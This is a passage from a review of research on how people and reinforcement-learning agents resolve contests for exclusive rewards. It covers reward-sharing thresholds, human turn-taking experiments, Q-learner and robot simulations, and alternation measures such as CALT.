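Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, turn the idea of a sharing threshold into a measure for any social dilemma. They require that an agent's cooperation raises the group's total reward whatever the others do, that each agent sometimes has a reason to defect, and that everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They call the dilemma resolved when an outcome with the highest total reward is dominant, meaning that each agent's part in it is its best choice whatever the others do.

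The *symmetrical self-interest level* is the largest fraction of its own reward that each agent can keep while equal sharing still resolves the dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating, suppose each player keeps a fraction k of its reward and gives the rest to the other. A player who defects then gains k but loses 3(1 − k). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when k ≤ 3/4, so the level is 3/4. The level for Chicken is 2/3.

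The *general self-interest level* is the largest fraction of its reward that every agent can keep when any table of weights is allowed. Suppose three players sit in a circle and cooperating gives 3 only to the next player. Under equal sharing, each player gives some of its reward to a player whose cooperation doesn't benefit it, so each can keep only 3/5. If each player shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 3/4. With more players in the circle, the general level stays at 3/4, while the symmetrical level falls to 1/4 for ten players.

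Willis and colleagues find the best weights with a *linear program*, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It maximises a number z under these conditions:

- Every agent keeps at least a fraction z of its reward.
- All weights are between 0 and 1, and each agent's weights add up to 1.
- For every agent and every combination of the others' choices, cooperating leaves the agent with at least as much income as defecting.

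The last condition produces n·2ⁿ⁻¹ inequalities, which is 12 for three agents and more than a million for 17. Their program took 86 seconds on a laptop to solve a game with 17 agents, and each further agent roughly tripled the time.

### Does the definition fit an exclusive reward?

If cooperating means yielding, cooperation does not always raise the total reward. Yielding to an agent that rushes raises the total from 2c to r, but yielding to one that also yields lowers it from r to 0. Mutual yielding is better than mutual rushing only if c is negative. The linear program can make yielding weakly dominant for both agents only by having them swap their entire rewards, and then nobody collects the prize.

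Willis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with asymmetric outcomes in a game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, where three players do best when exactly two cooperate. Equal sharing leaves the players identical, so it can't make cooperating dominant for two of them and defecting dominant for the third. Unequal sharing can, if the players agree in advance who will defect, but then some can keep only 3/11 of their rewards.

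In the contest for the goal, even unequal weights cannot make rushing dominant for one agent and yielding dominant for the other. Suppose the agents agree that A will win. Yielding is dominant for B only if B is willing to yield even when A yields too, so B must pass all of its own reward to A. But then, if B rushed, A would get r by yielding and at most 2c by colliding. Rushing is therefore not dominant for A when c is below r/2, which is exactly when collisions are wasteful.

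A one-sided transfer comes close, though. Let r = 100 and c = 20, and suppose only A promises to pass on 30% of its reward. If both rush, A gets 14 and B gets 26. If only A rushes, A gets 70 and B gets 30. A gets nothing when it yields, so it always rushes. B then does best by yielding, which gives it 30 instead of 26. Yielding isn't dominant for B, but the outcome is still predictable. A learner in B's place wouldn't have to reason it out, because it would face an opponent that always rushes. Any promise above c/(r − c), here 25%, has this effect. Requiring a dominant outcome therefore seems too strict for this kind of game.

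Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a weaker test. They add α times the group's total to every player's payoff and find the smallest α for which some best outcome is an equilibrium. They calculate it by dividing a player's gain from deviating by the group's loss. An agent that should yield but rushes gains c and costs the group r − 2c, so α is 20/60, or one third. This creates the same incentives as s = 0.2. But the test leaves out the problem of who goes. It gives α = 0 for the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and for the contest with c = 0.

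Defining cooperation as an agreed schedule of alternation removes the mismatch. For any c between 0 and r/2, the choice between alternating and always rushing meets every condition Willis and colleagues set. The symmetrical self-interest level is 1 − c/r, or 0.8 at c = 20. By this measure, the dilemma is milder than their Prisoner's Dilemma, but the calculation assumes that the agents already have a schedule.

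### Estimating the level from trained agents

In a Markov game there are far too many policies to list in a table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the level by training independent learners:

1. They first train without sharing, starting with one agent and gradually adding the rest.
2. They continue training while lowering the fraction that each agent keeps, in nine stages, down to a team reward. Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes, and they repeat the whole process with five random seeds.
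3. They choose the largest kept fraction at which the group's total reward is not significantly worse than at the best stage.

The test is deliberately hard because it starts with agents trained to be selfish. If reward sharing changes even their behaviour, there is probably no selfish pattern left for agents to settle into as they learn.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never return once it is bare. The total reward averaged 295 when the agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the level is between 29% and 33%. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The level there was between 25% and 29%. These agents had to give away about 70% of their rewards or more, although both levels are well above the 14% that each would keep under a team reward. The estimates depend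 on the starting point. Agents that had only trained alone could keep slightly more and still learn to cooperate, but they learned more slowly.

Sharing did not improve the total in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. When Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish agents, the group did best with one selfish agent among five. The game therefore does not meet their definition, for the same reason as the contest for the goal.

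None of these games is a race for one prize, so the percentages don't carry over to exclusive rewards. But in a closely related result from Commons Harvest, a single agent trained alone collected more apples than all seven together, even when the seven had a team reward. All seven would have earned more if one had harvested while the others stood in an empty corner, but they never learned to do this. Agents did specialise in Clean Up, where one learned to clean full time, harvested nothing and earned only its share of the others' apples. This arrangement is more like a monopoly with shared income than like taking turns.

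### Objections to sharing

The most obvious objection to reward sharing is free-riding, since an agent that gets a share of every prize may leave the work to others. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and a team reward makes it worse because each agent's payoff depends little on its own actions. Suppose ten agents split a prize of 100 equally and the winner loses 15 getting to the goal. The winner would receive only 10, so no agent would go. The natural remedy is to share no more than necessary. With two agents and c = 20, any s between 0.2 and 0.5 makes yielding worthwhile and still leaves the winner better off. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues got their best results at the self-interest level rather than with a team reward. They suggest this is because each agent has a larger personal stake.

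Another objection is that agents rarely know one another's rewards. This is less of a problem for a fixed rule, which needs only a common currency and someone to enforce the payments, than for an altruistic agent, which needs to know the others' rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, reply that an altruistic agent can learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees the others do. This works best when the same events reward everyone and the agent has experienced those events itself. It is harder when only one agent can win, because an agent that has never won doesn't know what winning is worth. Their method also didn't get agents to take turns by itself. In a game where some agents must give up reward so that others can leave a room, the same agents did so every time.

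It is harder still to tell from behaviour whether an agent is altruistic. An agent that yields may care about the other agent or may simply not want the prize. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can distinguish these two motives by watching the same agents in different groups.

Finally, the agents have to agree to share. Willis and colleagues concede that a player in Chicken who expects the other to swerve would refuse, because it expects 4 without the agreement and 3 with it. An agent that expects its rival to yield would give up 20 of its 100 by accepting s = 0.2. An agent that expects always to yield has little reason to accept this share either, because it would get 20, the same as in a collision, and the winner would get the whole gain of 60.

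A one-sided promise needs no agreement and can benefit both agents. With the 30% promise, they earn 70 and 30 instead of 20 each. But each would rather be the one that promises. If both promise, they are identical again, so one of them has to commit first.

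## Experiments with two contestants: people and simple learners

In the Battle of the Exes, the coffee-shop game that Hawkins and Goldstone devised, the player who gives way still gets the smaller of two prizes, so the game resembles a contest for an exclusive reward with sharing built in. Researchers have since tested several kinds of simulated learner in the same game, which allows a fairly direct comparison with people.

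### How the experiment with people worked

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person kept the same partner throughout. Some pairs played under "ballistic" rules, in which both players made a single choice at the same time each round. Others played under "dynamic" rules, in which players could see each other move. Players under the dynamic rules could secretly set a first destination during a three-second countdown before moving. The two prizes changed places at random from round to round.

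Each target had a ring around it. If both figures were inside the ring when one of them reached the target, this counted as a collision and neither player got anything. Otherwise the first to arrive took that target's prize and the other player automatically received the other prize, wherever their figure was, so a player who gave way didn't have to go and fetch the smaller prize.

Pairs with prizes of 1 and 2 cents played 60 rounds, and pairs with prizes of 1 and 4 cents played 50. A pair that never collided would earn a total of $1.80 in the first condition and $2.50 in the second, so the stakes were very low even in the "high stakes" condition.

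The experiment used three measures. Efficiency is the money a pair earned divided by the money available. Fairness is the number of times the less successful player took the larger prize, divided by the number of times the other did. Stability depends on *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability given the previous round's outcome. A perfectly predictable outcome has a surprisal of 0, so lower numbers mean more stable behaviour. Hawkins and Goldstone calculated surprisal once from who won and once from who went where, and kept the lower figure. The first calculation picks up the regularity of players taking turns to win, and the second that of each player always going to the same place.

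They analysed 223 pairs, leaving out those in which someone quit or stopped paying attention:

| Version | Prizes in cents | Pairs | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 1 and 2 | 52 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| One choice | 1 and 4 | 56 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Visible movement | 1 and 2 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Visible movement | 1 and 4 | 69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

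Papadopoulos and colleagues object that this experiment and most later ones lack a comparison with the scores of random players. In the version with one choice, two players who choose at random collide half the time, so their efficiency is 0.50. The human pairs did clearly better. A pair would reach an efficiency of 0.70 by choosing at random in 60% of the rounds and never colliding in the rest.

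The fairness scores are much less impressive. Random players, who split the larger prizes by luck, would average about 0.75 over 50 or 60 rounds, which is above every human figure in the table. A fairness of 0.69 is therefore no evidence that a typical pair took turns. The average combines pairs that alternated almost perfectly with pairs in which one player took the larger prize most of the time.

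### What visible movement and higher stakes changed

Visible movement raised efficiency by about 0.15 at both levels of stakes. A player who saw the other heading for the larger prize could turn away before they collided. Hawkins and Goldstone call this peeling off and used it to time yielding. They scored a round 0 if the players headed for different targets from the start, and 1 if neither gave way. Scores in between are the fraction of the round that passed before one player gave way.

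Players at first held out longer when the prizes were 1 and 4 cents (high stakes) than when they were 1 and 2 cents (low stakes). After about a fifth of the rounds, the high-stakes pairs had less conflict, and this remained true for the rest of the game. In the low-stakes pairs, conflict rose again in the last few rounds, when little time remained to benefit from continued cooperation.

The same contrast appears in the stability scores. Higher stakes made behaviour more stable when players could see each other move, with surprisal falling from 0.71 to 0.56, but made no significant difference when they couldn't. Hawkins and Goldstone explain this by what players lose when they argue. When little is at stake, players can sort out each round as it comes, like pedestrians in a crowd, but as the stakes rise, early conflicts push them to settle on a pattern that avoids repeating the dispute.

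This explanation fits the timing of the conflicts, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. Raising the larger prize from 2 to 4 cents also made the split more unequal, so either the larger prize or the wider gap could be responsible. The four conditions also ran in separate batches, which may have attracted somewhat different people.

A stable pair does not necessarily take turns. Surprisal is just as low when one player always wins. It is also low when each player keeps to one place and lets chance decide who gets more. Pairs that chose blind adopted this second arrangement more often than pairs that could see each other move. In a contest for a single goal, the players have only one place to go, so they would need some other signal to leave the result to chance.

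It is hard to say how much of the benefit of visible movement would remain if the loser got nothing. Hawkins and Goldstone say that players give way because the smaller prize is better than a collision. If the reward is exclusive and c = 0, a player gets the same reward for giving way as for colliding, so that reason no longer applies. When c is positive, players have a reason to keep going.

Some evidence suggests that quick reactions can help even then. Hawkins and Goldstone cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the median cooperation rate was 90% when players could change their action at any moment. It was about 50% when they made eight separate decisions in the same total time, and close to zero when they played a single round. But players in that game earned payoffs continuously, so a player who defected lost money as soon as the other responded,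 whereas a race for one prize pays out only at the end.

Seeing more of a partner doesn't always help, either. In *Experimental Emergence of Conventions in Humans*, Mohan and Biro gave pairs of people a colour-matching game and found that conventions formed later when people had more information. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, 9 of the 20 pairs that could see each other's screens in the first session developed a convention, compared with 10 of the 20 that couldn't. Matching colours doesn't require anyone to yield, though, so these results bear only on how people settle on a common pattern.

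### Taking turns when yielding has a price

A better test of yielding is a game in which the player who gives way would have earned more by colliding. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. A driver alone on the freeway gets 300 points, and the other driver loses 100. If both take the freeway, each gets 0, and if both take the side road, each loses 200. The freeway is the better choice whatever the other driver does.

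Adding 100 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged and shows how similar this game is to the contest for the goal. A driver who takes the freeway alone then gets r = 400, the driver who yields gets 0, and two drivers who collide get c = 100 each. The only difference from the contest for the goal is that both drivers lose 100 if both yield. Alternation is stable if the weight on the next round is at least 100/300, or one third.

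Helbing and colleagues conjecture that people tend to start alternating in such games when a pair earns more by making different choices than by making the same choice. In the notation of the contest for the goal, this condition is c < r/2.

Twenty-four pairs played the game for at least 300 rounds. The players couldn't communicate, but they knew that everyone could reach an average of 100 points per round. Since 100 points were worth one euro cent, a player who alternated perfectly for 300 rounds would earn €3.

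Stark, Helbing and colleagues (2008) report in *Alternating cooperation strategies in a Route Choice Game* that most players averaged close to 0 in the first 50 rounds, the payoff for two drivers who both insist on the freeway. Between rounds 250 and 300, the most common average was 100. Of the 24 pairs, 17 reached lasting cooperation. In a pair that they present as representative, regular alternation began only after round 220.

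To start alternating, the two players must first swap roads. If they change roads independently, in fractions f₁ and f₂ of the rounds, they both change in a fraction f₁f₂, and in half of those cases they go in opposite directions. The expected wait for the first swap is therefore 2/(f₁f₂) rounds, which is 8 rounds if each player changes half the time and 200 if each changes one time in ten. This is a minimum for the expected time to start alternating, because the first swap doesn't always lead to a second.

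The formula fitted the experiments well, and it helps explain the failures. Some players hardly ever changed roads. Stark and colleagues describe a failed pair in which the player who changed less often earned more, much like the bully in the theory of repeated contests. They also note that a player whose offers to alternate get no response may stop making them.

Two further results suggest that people had trouble thinking of alternation as well as accepting the sacrifice it requires. When the experimenters hinted that players could reach 100 points per round "by variable, situation-dependent decisions", players changed roads 75% more often and swaps became more frequent. Stark and colleagues also put people who had played in pairs into groups of four, where a swap that splits the group evenly is much less likely by chance. If everyone changes roads half the time, the expected wait for such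 a swap rises from 8 rounds to about 43. They take the success of this arrangement as a sign that inventing alternation may be harder than becoming willing to cooperate.

The route game is the closest of these human experiments to a setting with an exclusive reward and a positive collision payoff. Its results are encouraging because most pairs learned to take turns yielding, even though they gave up points each time they yielded. But they learned slowly, and the experimenters had first told them how much everyone could earn.

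### Q-learners in the same game

In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) had two independent Q-learners play both versions of the Battle of the Exes. Each agent's state included the outcome of the previous round (the larger prize, the smaller prize or a collision). In the version with visible movement, the state also included the agents' current positions between the two targets. These learners therefore had enough information to tell whose turn it was.

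They also had an advantage over Q-learners whose updates stop at the end of each contest. In the version with one choice, each round is a single step, and the state that follows it is the start of the next round. The discount factor γ therefore serves as δ, the weight on the next contest, and the learned value of yielding now can include the value of winning next time.

Even so, learning was very slow. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla report that the learners can always achieve turn-taking in this version with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 rounds. They credit this result to a thesis by Bernat Puig Camps, then in progress, and don't claim that turn-taking is impossible at other settings. They report that people needed around 25 rounds. Even if people had needed all 60 rounds they played, the learners would have taken over 1,600 times as many.

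The need for a discount factor above 0.995 is surprising, because in theory alternation requires no patience when agents that collide get nothing. An agent whose turn it is to yield gets the smaller prize if it yields and nothing if it fights. The same is true of an agent that always yields, so monopoly is also stable. The discount factor must therefore affect which stable pattern the learners find, rather than whether alternation would last once they found it.

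In the version with visible movement, the learners, unlike people, learned to put off the decision by switching endlessly between the two targets. The rounds became longer and longer until Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla imposed a time limit and gave both agents 0 when time ran out. They say they are unsure of the consequences of this choice. When they raised the discount factor to 0.99, turn-taking disappeared.

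A plausible reason is that γ also determines how much delay within a round reduces the value of a reward. A prize of 4 that arrives ten steps later is worth 1.4 now at γ = 0.9 and 3.6 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a high γ therefore loses little by waiting for the other to yield, and if both wait, neither gets anything. So a high γ can keep agents from finishing the current round, even though it helps them value the next one.

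The finished thesis by Puig Camps is more optimistic. According to Papadopoulos (2020), in *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents*, Puig Camps studied pairs of Q-learners and of agents using SARSA, a variant that updates the table with the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available. Puig Camps argues that each agent becomes more predictable as it explores less, which gives the other a steadier environment to learn from, and concludes that cooperation is the rule in such settings.

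That argument explains why two learners might reach a stable pattern, but not why they would take turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the result as convergence to stable deterministic strategies under specific learning rates and exploration settings, but in the Battle of the Exes, a monopoly is also stable, deterministic and fully efficient.

### Making agents mind being behind

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla suspected that people take turns quickly because they compare their earnings. They therefore changed what each agent tries to maximise:

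utility = own reward − e · max(0, R_other − R_own) − g · max(0, R_own − R_other)

R is the sum of an agent's last two rewards. The weight e sets how much utility an agent loses when it is behind, and g how much it loses when it is ahead. The paper calls the case where e is larger than g *loss aversion*. With g = 0, though, this amounts to envy, since an agent loses utility only when the other has earned more.

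Summing rewards over two rounds matters because it penalizes a monopoly but not alternation. Suppose the prizes are 4 and 1, with e = 0.5 and g = 0. An agent that always takes the smaller prize has earned 2 over the last two rounds, while its rival has earned 8. Half the difference, 3, is subtracted from its reward of 1, leaving −2. Permanent collisions would give it 0, so it has a reason to fight the monopoly. If the agents alternate, each earns 5 over any two rounds and neither reward is reduced.

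In simulations with 100 pairs, 10,000 rounds, a learning rate of 0.3 and γ = 0.9, raising e from 0 to 0.5 increased fairness to 1 in both versions of the game. It also stopped the endless switching in the version with visible movement. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla conclude that loss aversion speeds up turn-taking when agents choose once and makes it possible when they move.

The fairness measure weakens this conclusion. It counts how often each agent took the larger prize, so it can't distinguish alternation from long runs of wins by one agent and then the other. It also gives a score of 1, or perfectly fair, to a pair in which neither agent ever gets the larger prize, such as a pair that always collides. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla report that some pairs may always collide, although they suspect these pairs just needed more rounds. The simulations also don't match human speed, since the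 agents were still exploring at random until round 8,500.

With a strictly exclusive reward, the same rule would be riskier. An agent that always yields a prize of 100 would earn 0 over two contests while its rival earned 200, so with e = 0.5 each contest would count as −100, whereas colliding forever would give it 0. Envy would break up the monopoly but also give the agent a strong reason to rush at a rival that never yields. Reward sharing instead makes yielding to such a rival more attractive. Envy can lead to turn-taking only if both agents find the alternating pattern before they get stuck in collisions.

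### Agents with reflexes and memory

Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, wanted a learner that could match people within the same 50 or 60 rounds. They built simulated robots controlled by two layers. The lower layer has fixed reflexes that steer a robot towards the prizes and away from the other robot. The upper layer learns from the outcome of the previous round whether to go for the larger prize, go for the smaller one or leave the choice to the reflexes. When it picks a prize, it switches off the robot's attraction to the other prize.

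With visible movement, the pairs reached an efficiency of 0.86 with prizes of 2 and 1 and 0.88 with prizes of 4 and 1, not significantly different from people. Their fairness was also close to the human scores. When they had to choose once and could not react, their efficiency fell to about 0.45, slightly worse than choosing at random, compared with about 0.70 for people.

Freire and colleagues also tested each layer alone. In the version with visible movement, robots with only the reflexes had an efficiency of 0.46 or 0.51, depending on the prizes, and robots with only the learning layer had 0.46 or 0.45. The combination works because the learning layer can send the robots towards different prizes, and the reflexes can prevent a collision when it doesn't. The robots with only reflexes had fairness scores of 0.71 and 0.74, higher than the robots with both layers, even though they wasted about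 half the available reward, roughly as much as random play would.

Freire and colleagues infer from the complete model's success that agents need no advanced social reasoning to solve this kind of problem. That seems right for avoiding collisions. But the robots yield partly because their designers gave them a reflex to turn away and chose the learning parameters to fit the human data. The model's success is therefore weaker evidence that yielding emerges from rewards alone.

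The model's behaviour was also less stable than people's. With visible movement, its surprisal was 1.17 at low stakes and 1.09 at high stakes, against 0.71 and 0.56 for people. Some of its pairs settled into turn-taking and others into a monopoly, most often when stakes were high, but on average the pairs resolved many rounds case by case instead of following a pattern.

Freire and colleagues raised the larger prize in steps from 1 to 32 while keeping the smaller one at 1. The larger the gap between the prizes, the less often the robots' reflexes determined the outcome. They predict that people will also form conventions faster as the gap widens, but an experiment with only two sets of prizes is not enough to test this.

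They propose adding long-term memory to help agents learn rules. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention later work of this kind, including a 2022 thesis by Lopez Hernandez on agents that store and reuse sequences of past experience (episodic memory). These studies mainly tried to match human scores on efficiency, fairness and stability. Lopez Hernandez also compared the agents with randomised controls, which is unusual for this game.

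### What people bring that the learners lack

The most obvious difference is that people knew the payoffs before they started. In the coffee-shop experiment, the screen showed the value of each prize, and in the route game, the instructions stated what players could earn together. The Q-learners had to discover the payoffs by trial and error. Some of the gap between 25 rounds and 100,000 must come from this, but none of these experiments measures how much, because none had people play without knowing the rewards.

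People also already know about taking turns. Freire and colleagues point out that a person can adopt this as a single rule, whereas their learning layer has to learn separately what to do after winning and after losing. The hint in the route game comes closest to testing this explanation. It made players vary their choices more, which is consistent with the idea of taking turns being what was missing, but the hint never mentioned turns.

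Unlike the learners, people can also treat a partner as someone who will respond. A player who gives way may mean it as an offer, and Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people understand an implicit signal such as "I won last time, your turn now". The learners have no model of the other agent's intentions. Freire and colleagues call their model minimally social because the other robot affects its decisions only through the reflex and the last outcome. To test whether reciprocity matters, researchers could have people play against a program and tell only some of them that their opponent is a program.

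The evidence for envy is even more indirect. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla show that a dislike of being behind can change what Q-learners do, so it could explain human behaviour, but they didn't measure whether people in the game disliked being behind. A direct test would vary how much players could learn about each other's earnings.

The human experiments tested whether visible movement, different prizes and a hint change behaviour, and all three had some effect. They don't establish that people alternate because they understand the game. Helbing and colleagues found that a trial-and-error learner, which tends to repeat choices that brought good results and change those that didn't, could reproduce their main results for two and four players. They built it to explain those results, so other learners might not do the same. Still, its success means that the slow discovery of turn-taking in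 the route game may depend less on insight than people's speed in the coffee-shop game suggests.

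## Experiments with two to ten simulated learners

Unlike a player in the coffee-shop game, an agent that gives way in the Honey-Jar Game gets nothing. In two 2026 papers, *The Coordination Gap* and *Temporal Fair Division*, Papadopoulos and colleagues report how independent Q-learners play it in groups of two, three, five, eight and ten. Their experiments come closest so far to directly testing whether learners yield a reward that only one of them can get.

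### How the simulations work

Each agent has its own path of three positions: a start, a halfway point and the goal. In every round, all the agents choose at the same time whether to move one step forward or stay still. They can't go back. The episode ends when at least one agent reaches the goal, and all the agents return to the start for the next episode.

An agent's state always includes everyone's position. In some cases it also includes a record of which agent, if any, was the sole winner of the previous episode. With two agents, only four arrangements of positions leave anyone a choice, because the episode ends once an agent reaches the goal. An agent that sees only positions therefore has a table of eight numbers to learn, one for each action in each arrangement. An agent that also sees the record has 24, because the last winner may be A, B or nobody.

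The learning rate is 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.999. All the agents lower their exploration rate on the same schedule, from 0.9 to 0.004 over the first three quarters of the episodes. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a rule of thumb to train larger groups for longer, from 1,000 episodes for two agents to 385,281 for ten. Runs took between about five minutes and about 20 hours.

For the random baseline, each agent chooses between moving and staying with equal probability in every round, for 10,000 episodes at each group size. Papadopoulos and colleagues also derive the baseline from probability theory. A random agent reaches the goal in round t with probability (t − 1)/2ᵗ if no other agent ends the episode first, which is 1/4 for the second and third rounds and 3/16 for the fourth. Because arrival times are spread out, two random agents arrive together in only 18.5% of episodes, and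 the other 81.5% have a lone winner without any learning. With ten random agents, only 19.3% of episodes have a lone winner.

### What total rewards leave out

*Efficiency* is again the share of the available reward that the agents collect, and here 100 is available per episode. *Reward fairness* compares the agents' total rewards. *The Coordination Gap* divides the poorest agent's total by the richest agent's, while *Temporal Fair Division* divides the average total by the richest agent's.

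A two-agent monopoly scores 0 by the first definition and 0.5 by the second. If nine out of ten agents earn the same amount and the tenth earns nothing, the scores are 0 and 0.9. *Temporal Fair Division* reports a reward fairness of 0.490 for two learners, but two agents can't score below 0.5 under its own formula. Both papers also report 0.921 for one of the three-agent groups. The published values therefore probably all follow the first definition.

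Neither efficiency nor reward fairness depends on the order of the wins, and chance alone can produce high fairness. Two random agents each win about half of the episodes that have a single winner, so their reward fairness is 0.972.

### A score for alternation

Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla (2021), in *Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents' Turn-Taking*, introduced six scores for how close a group comes to perfect alternation, with one lone win per agent in every n episodes. The main one is called CALT, for "complete alternation". To calculate it, a researcher takes every window of n consecutive episodes, including overlapping ones, and gives each window the score

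(f/τ)² × [sum of (n − y) over the window] / [n(n − 1)]

Here f is the number of agents that reach the goal at least once in the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and y is the number of agents that arrive in a given episode. The first factor is low when the same agents keep arriving. The second is 1 if exactly one agent arrives in every episode and 0 if all agents always arrive together. CALT is the average over all windows.

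Suppose A and B play five episodes. A wins the first, B the second and third, they collide in the fourth, and A wins the fifth. There are four windows of two episodes:

| Window | f | τ | First factor | Second factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B, collision | 2 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Collision, A | 2 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

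The average is 0.42. In a monopoly, every window looks like the second row, so the score is 0.25.

The same four values give the score for random play. Both episodes in a two-episode window have a lone winner 66.4% of the time. Half of these windows have different winners and score 1, and half have the same winner and score 0.25. Another 30.2% of windows contain one collision and score 0.22, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.48, close to the 0.486 that the simulated random agents scored. A two-agent monopoly therefore scores about half as much as random play, even though it wastes no reward and random play wastes almost a fifth. A CALT below the random baseline means that wins rotate less than they would by chance, but the agents don't necessarily earn less.

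CALT separates patterns that have the same totals:

| Ten contests between A and B | Efficiency | Reward fairness | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always collide | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| A always wins | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A wins five times, then B does | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| They alternate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It also assumes a particular view of what is best. A pair that never collided and chose each winner by coin toss would score 0.625 in the long run. The Thue–Morse order, the fairest for very patient players, would score 0.75.

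With three or more agents, CALT can give scores that are too high. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a repeating pattern in which A wins twice and then B and C arrive together. B and C never win alone, but the pattern scores 0.47, above the 0.359 that three random agents get, because CALT counts a shared arrival as reaching the goal. The same pattern scores 0 under AALT, a stricter variant that credits only agents with exactly one lone win in the window.

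They also propose a quicker measure, *rotational periodicity*, which scores each agent separately. Half of an agent's score is the ratio between its average wait between lone wins and the ideal wait of n − 1 episodes, with the smaller number divided by the larger. The other half measures how close its number of lone wins is to an equal share, and falls to 0 if it has no lone wins or at least twice its share. The group's score is the average over agents. Across 30 sets of results, rotational periodicity ranked the groups almost exactly as CALT did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and took between a twentieth and a sixth of the computing time.

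### The learners did worse than chance

The table gives CALT for the version of the game in which each agent in a partial tie gets r/n. The last column shows 1/n², the score if the same agent always wins.

| Agents | Training episodes | Random agents | Learners with a record of the last winner | Learners that see only positions | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.486 | 0.322 | 0.315 | 0.250 |
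| 3 | 4,721 | 0.359 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 31,839 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 174,583 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 385,281 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

Both kinds of learner scored below random agents at every group size. Learners with a record of the last winner scored 34% below random agents in pairs, 74% below in groups of five and 57% below in groups of ten.

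Papadopoulos and colleagues convert CALT into an equivalent number of perfectly alternating agents by multiplying its square root by n. The result is x when x agents rotate perfectly and the others never move. Ten learners with the record were equivalent to 2.19 alternating agents, and ten that saw only positions were equivalent to 1.28. A single agent that always wins scores 1, the lowest meaningful reference point, and ten random agents score 3.33.

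The authors emphasise that conventional measures hide this failure. That is true of reward fairness, but less so of efficiency, as the results for learners that see only positions show:

| Agents | Learners' reward fairness | Learners' efficiency | Random agents' efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.666 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.517 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.457 | 0.727 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.402 | 0.526 |
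| 10 | 0.989 | 0.409 | 0.443 |

For three or more agents, reward fairness is above 0.9, while efficiency mostly falls as the group grows. But the learners also collected less than random agents at every group size, so comparing their efficiency with the random baseline is as useful here as the new scores for showing that something was wrong.

### A monopoly in pairs, a crowd in larger groups

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the pairs settled into a monopoly, and the totals are consistent with this. An efficiency of 0.666 over 1,000 episodes means about 666 lone wins, and a reward fairness of 0.490 means that one agent had about 447 of them and the other 219. If the first agent won all of the last 250 episodes, when exploration had almost stopped, the two would have shared the earlier wins almost equally, with 197 and 219.

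In larger groups, however, several agents usually reached the goal together. EALT, another of the six scores, multiplies the number of lone wins in a window by the number of different agents that reach the goal, and divides by n². For ten agents it would be 0.1 under a monopoly, but the learners that saw only positions scored 0.014. Nearly all of these learners reached the goal at some point in most windows, so the low score means only 1% or 2% of episodes had a lone winner, compared with 19% for random agents.

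A possible explanation is that all ten agents learned to move forward in every situation, so that only exploration separates them. An agent that chooses at random with probability ε would then move in any given round with probability 1 − ε/2, and reach the goal in the second round with probability (1 − ε/2)². Averaging over the published exploration schedule gives a CALT of about 0.016, an EALT of about 0.014 and an efficiency of about 0.41, which almost exactly match the reported values of 0.016, 0.014 and 0.409. Other behaviour could produce similar averages.

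This also explains the high reward fairness. When every agent rushes, which one falls behind depends on exploration, and the differences even out over hundreds of thousands of episodes. The agents do equally well because they all receive the same small rewards from ties.

Three agents did slightly better than that. Their efficiency was 0.517, compared with about 0.41 if they had rushed constantly. Probably two often arrived together while the third was left out, a pattern that yields two thirds of the full reward. In one configuration, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one agent took part in far fewer partial ties than the others but won alone about as often. Game theory predicts this crowding, since the stable outcomes of a single contest are those in which n − 1 or n agents arrive.

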